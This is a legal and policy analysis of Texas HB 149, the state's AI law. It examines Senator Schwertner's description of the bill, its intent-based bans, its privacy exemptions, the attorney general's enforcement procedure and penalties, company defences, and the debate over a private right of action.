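Schwertner does not appear to have issued a press release on HB 149. The Texas Senate's *Newsletters* page lists only his issues from 2013 and 2018, and he has made no known public remarks on the law since it passed. He almost certainly said more in hearings and floor sessions than reporters quoted, and the Senate keeps video of both.

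Schwertner's opening line on May 1 closely follows the statement of intent that the Texas Senate Research Center had published the day before. That statement repeats a sentence from the House committee's bill analysis. Senators often present bills from prepared notes, so the line is weak evidence of what he personally cared about. He left out the statement's mention of "public safety", but an omission from one spoken sentence is probably not significant.

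The same statement describes the problem behind the bill as unchecked AI systems that may "inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". Most of HB 149's bans, however, apply only to people who intend to cause harm.

### What "outcomes-based" means

Capriglione gave the fullest explanation of the phrase. In remarks that Texas Scorecard published after the signing, he said HB 149 avoids "over-regulating the technical inputs of artificial intelligence" and focuses on "what AI systems can and cannot do". He presumably used "inputs" to mean how a company designs, tests and documents its system. HB 149 mostly leaves that to the company, whereas HB 1709 regulated some of it through reports and impact assessments.

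Schwertner's description is fair in this sense. But "outcome" normally means a result, and most of the bans depend on intent. The table lists the bans in the Texas Legislature's enrolled text.

| Prohibited use | Who must obey | Required intent or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | Everyone | The person "intentionally aims" to do this |
| Unlawful discrimination | Everyone, except that insurers providing insurance are exempt if insurance law covers them, and federally insured banks comply by following banking law | Intent to discriminate |
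| Infringing constitutional rights | Everyone | "Sole intent" |
| Producing child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes | Everyone | "Sole intent" |
| Sexual text conversations by a system imitating a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution |
| Social scoring | Government | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data or online images without consent | Government | Purpose of identifying a specific person |

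The two government bans come closest to regulating outcomes. A social score is illegal only if it leads or could lead to unfair treatment or a violation of someone's rights. The biometric ban applies only if gathering the data would infringe a right, whether or not the agency intends it to.

"Sole intent" is the hardest test to meet, because any other purpose defeats it, as the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out. The maker of a photo app that produces sexual deepfakes could argue that the app also has innocent uses. The House committee's version directed courts to consider a system's marketing and terms of use when judging intent in such cases, but the enrolled bill does not.

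The Senate moved one ban closer to Capriglione's description. The House text prohibited systems "capable of" sexual conversation while imitating a child, and the final law covers only systems that engage in such conversation. The change should help the developer of a general chatbot that could produce these conversations but blocks them.

Schwertner's phrase "clearly-defined harms" is partly accurate. The Texas Civil Justice League accepted that the bill was much more specific than the first draft. But it found the definition of "protected class" vague because it covers any "characteristic, quality, belief, or status" that civil rights laws protect, so a company has to look up those laws to know which groups count. NetChoice, a technology trade association, told the House committee that the bill's definition of "intent" was unclear, and the enrolled bill does not define the word.

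### A tenant-screening example

Suppose a property company in Austin uses an AI tool to screen rental applicants. The tool rejects older people more often because it marks down anyone without recent pay slips, and many retired people have none. Neither the company nor the tool's developer wanted this.

HB 149 does not prohibit a landlord from using a screening tool just because it rejects older applicants more often. The discrimination ban requires intent, and the bill states that a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent. The attorney general could still use the rejection rates alongside other evidence, such as an email from a manager asking for younger tenants. The case would be harder if the company had only learned about the pattern and kept using the tool, because courts in constitutional discrimination cases have generally treated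 knowing about an effect as different from intending it.

Even the email might not be enough, because HB 149 bans only discrimination that already violates state or federal law. The bill lists age as a protected characteristic, but neither the federal nor the Texas fair housing law does. If the tool rejected Black applicants more often, HB 149 would still require intent, but the applicants might have a claim under federal housing law, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a policy can violate that law through its effects alone.

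HB 1709 would probably have treated the tool as high-risk if its score weighed heavily in the decision. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination, and the property company, unless it was a small business, would have had to assess the tool every year. These duties would at least have given someone a reason to look for the pattern. Texas Legislature records show that Schwertner's SB 2966 would also have covered the property company, but only through its undefined "framework" and one-dollar penalty.

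### Privacy and individual rights

HB 149 adds some privacy protection. A company that breaks the state's existing biometric consent law now also violates HB 149 and can face its penalties. Companies that process personal data for others must help them keep the data secure when an AI system collects or stores it.

Under the main exception, the consent law no longer applies to training on, processing or storing biometric identifiers to develop or offer an AI system, unless someone uses or deploys a system to identify a specific person. A company could probably train a voice generator on thousands of Texans' voiceprints without their consent.

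This is somewhat uncertain because the exemption does not mention capturing the voiceprints, the step that normally requires consent. But another provision is written on the assumption that companies will capture biometric data for training. It applies the usual rules on keeping and destroying that data if a company later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions.

The Senate's version also made the exemption more useful to companies building facial recognition. Under the House text, a company lost the exemption if it trained a system to identify people. Under the final law, it loses the exemption only when someone uses or deploys a system for that purpose, so it may not need consent while developing the product.

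HB 149's limits on government also have a gap. The bill's definition of biometric data excludes photographs, video and any data generated from them. The ban separately covers images from the internet and other public sources, but would probably not stop a police department from comparing a face on a security camera with driver's licence photos.

Schwertner's phrase "individual rights" is harder to interpret. By the time he spoke, the bill no longer included a right to appeal an AI system's decision, so he probably meant the bans on discrimination and on infringing constitutional rights. The law gives individuals little they can use themselves except notice from government agencies and health care providers and a way to complain to the attorney general.

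One provision may help companies. HB 149 bars courts from reading its enforcement chapter as imposing a requirement that harms "the rights or freedoms of any person", including free speech. Companies normally count as persons in Texas law, so a chatbot developer could argue that a ban on certain outputs violates its own freedom of speech.

### How enforcement works

Schwertner described the attorney general's powers accurately on May 1, but the quoted remark leaves out the conditions on them. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the chapter of state law that HB 149 created, sets out the process:

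1. A consumer complains through the attorney general's website.
2. The attorney general may send a civil investigative demand, a formal order for information. He can ask what kind of data trained the system, how the company measures its performance and what limitations it knows about.
3. If he decides that the company has broken the law, he must notify it in writing and name the provisions involved.
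4. The company has 60 days to fix the problem, document the fix and change its internal policies to prevent another violation.
5. If it fails to do this, he can sue for penalties, a court order and the state's legal costs.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon consider it unclear whether the attorney general can also send a demand on his own initiative.

The penalty depends on whether the court thinks the company could have fixed the violation, and the law does not explain how to decide this. The minimum is $10,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 for an uncurable one. Daily penalties for a continuing violation would total between $60,000 and $1.2 million over 30 days. The Tribune's figure of $100,000 is the maximum for a separate fine that a state licensing agency can impose after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action.

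A company that breaks its written promise to the attorney general about fixing a violation faces a penalty of only $10,000 to $12,000 for that breach. That gives a large company only a weak reason to keep the promise, though daily penalties could apply if the original violation continued.

Companies also have several defences. A developer is not liable when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, and the attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed. The law presumes that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although nothing in the chapter requires reasonable care. HB 1709 did require it, so the wording appears to be left over from that bill.

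The broadest defence protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, state guidelines or feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially follows a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under a literal reading, a customer's email alleging a violation would be enough, and the company could use the defence without fixing anything, though a court would probably resist that reading. The defence also fits oddly with bans on intentional misuse, since a company that discovers its own violation probably did not intend it.

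### Who should enforce the law

Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, partly agreed with Schwertner. He told the Tribune that he liked the bill's focus on "real harms". But he objected that HB 149 has no private right of action, so people cannot sue under it when a company violates their rights. Without such lawsuits, he said, AI laws often end up as "a lot of nice words and sentiments".

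Dunmoyer replied that the bill aimed for compliance rather than punishment. He said it gave industry "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape", and that Texans could get help through the complaint website. The Texas Public Policy Foundation had also praised the bill for giving businesses regulatory certainty, in *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 Out of the Texas House*.

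Welch is right that people depend heavily on one office, which may ignore their complaints. But a right to sue would not help most people harmed by accident, because they would still have to prove intent. The rejected tenant in Austin would probably lose. Dunmoyer is right that the law protects against private lawsuits, but the claim of "clear rules" is more doubtful because the law depends on intent and does not define it.

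The Texas Civil Justice League welcomed HB 149's lack of a private right of action, but it worried about giving too much discretion to an attorney general who might be "a politically ambitious public official with an axe to grind". In its example, an employer's AI tool rejects a job applicant for belonging to a group whose beliefs conflict with the employer's, and the attorney general could call this a violation of the applicant's First Amendment rights.

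The League's example is fairly weak. A private employer generally cannot violate the First Amendment, and Schwertner's first floor amendment, which came after the League's article, made a violation even harder to argue. The employer would face more legal risk if the group were religious, because employment law protects religion. But the League was also worried about bad publicity, and nothing in HB 149 prevents an attorney general from announcing a notice of violation to the press, even if he would lose in court.

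Shook, Hardy & Bacon read the bill as not covering job applicants, because its definition of a "consumer" excludes people acting in an employment context. That reading seems too broad, since the discrimination ban does not use the word "consumer". But the complaint website is for consumers, so a rejected applicant may have no formal way to trigger an investigation. There is no known lawsuit under HB 149 so far, which gives more reason to worry about too little enforcement than too much.

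### Innovation and the risks he left out

Schwertner's claim about flexibility matches the bill's text best. Private companies do not have to register their AI systems or assess them for bias, and outside health care they do not have to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. MultiState's *Scaled Back AI Governance Bill Sent to Texas Governor* (2025) called the bill "a victory for industry groups". Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* disagreed, warning that small businesses and open-source developers might struggle to comply. It called for exemptions for both. The final law has neither, even though HB 1709 had exempted small businesses. But HB 149 requires so little of most companies that the exemptions would not have made much difference.

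In his quoted remarks, Schwertner mentioned privacy and individual rights but otherwise spoke only of harms in general. Capriglione was more specific, mentioning child pornography, violent and financial crime, self-harm and social scoring. Schwertner is not on record discussing biased or mistaken AI decisions in connection with HB 149, although his SB 815 dealt with insurance denials and his committee had recommended bias audits only months earlier.

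His remarks also do not mention more extreme risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems, and HB 149 has no specific rules on them. Its ban on encouraging crime could apply to someone who built a system to incite hacking, but probably not to the developer of a general-purpose model that hackers misused.
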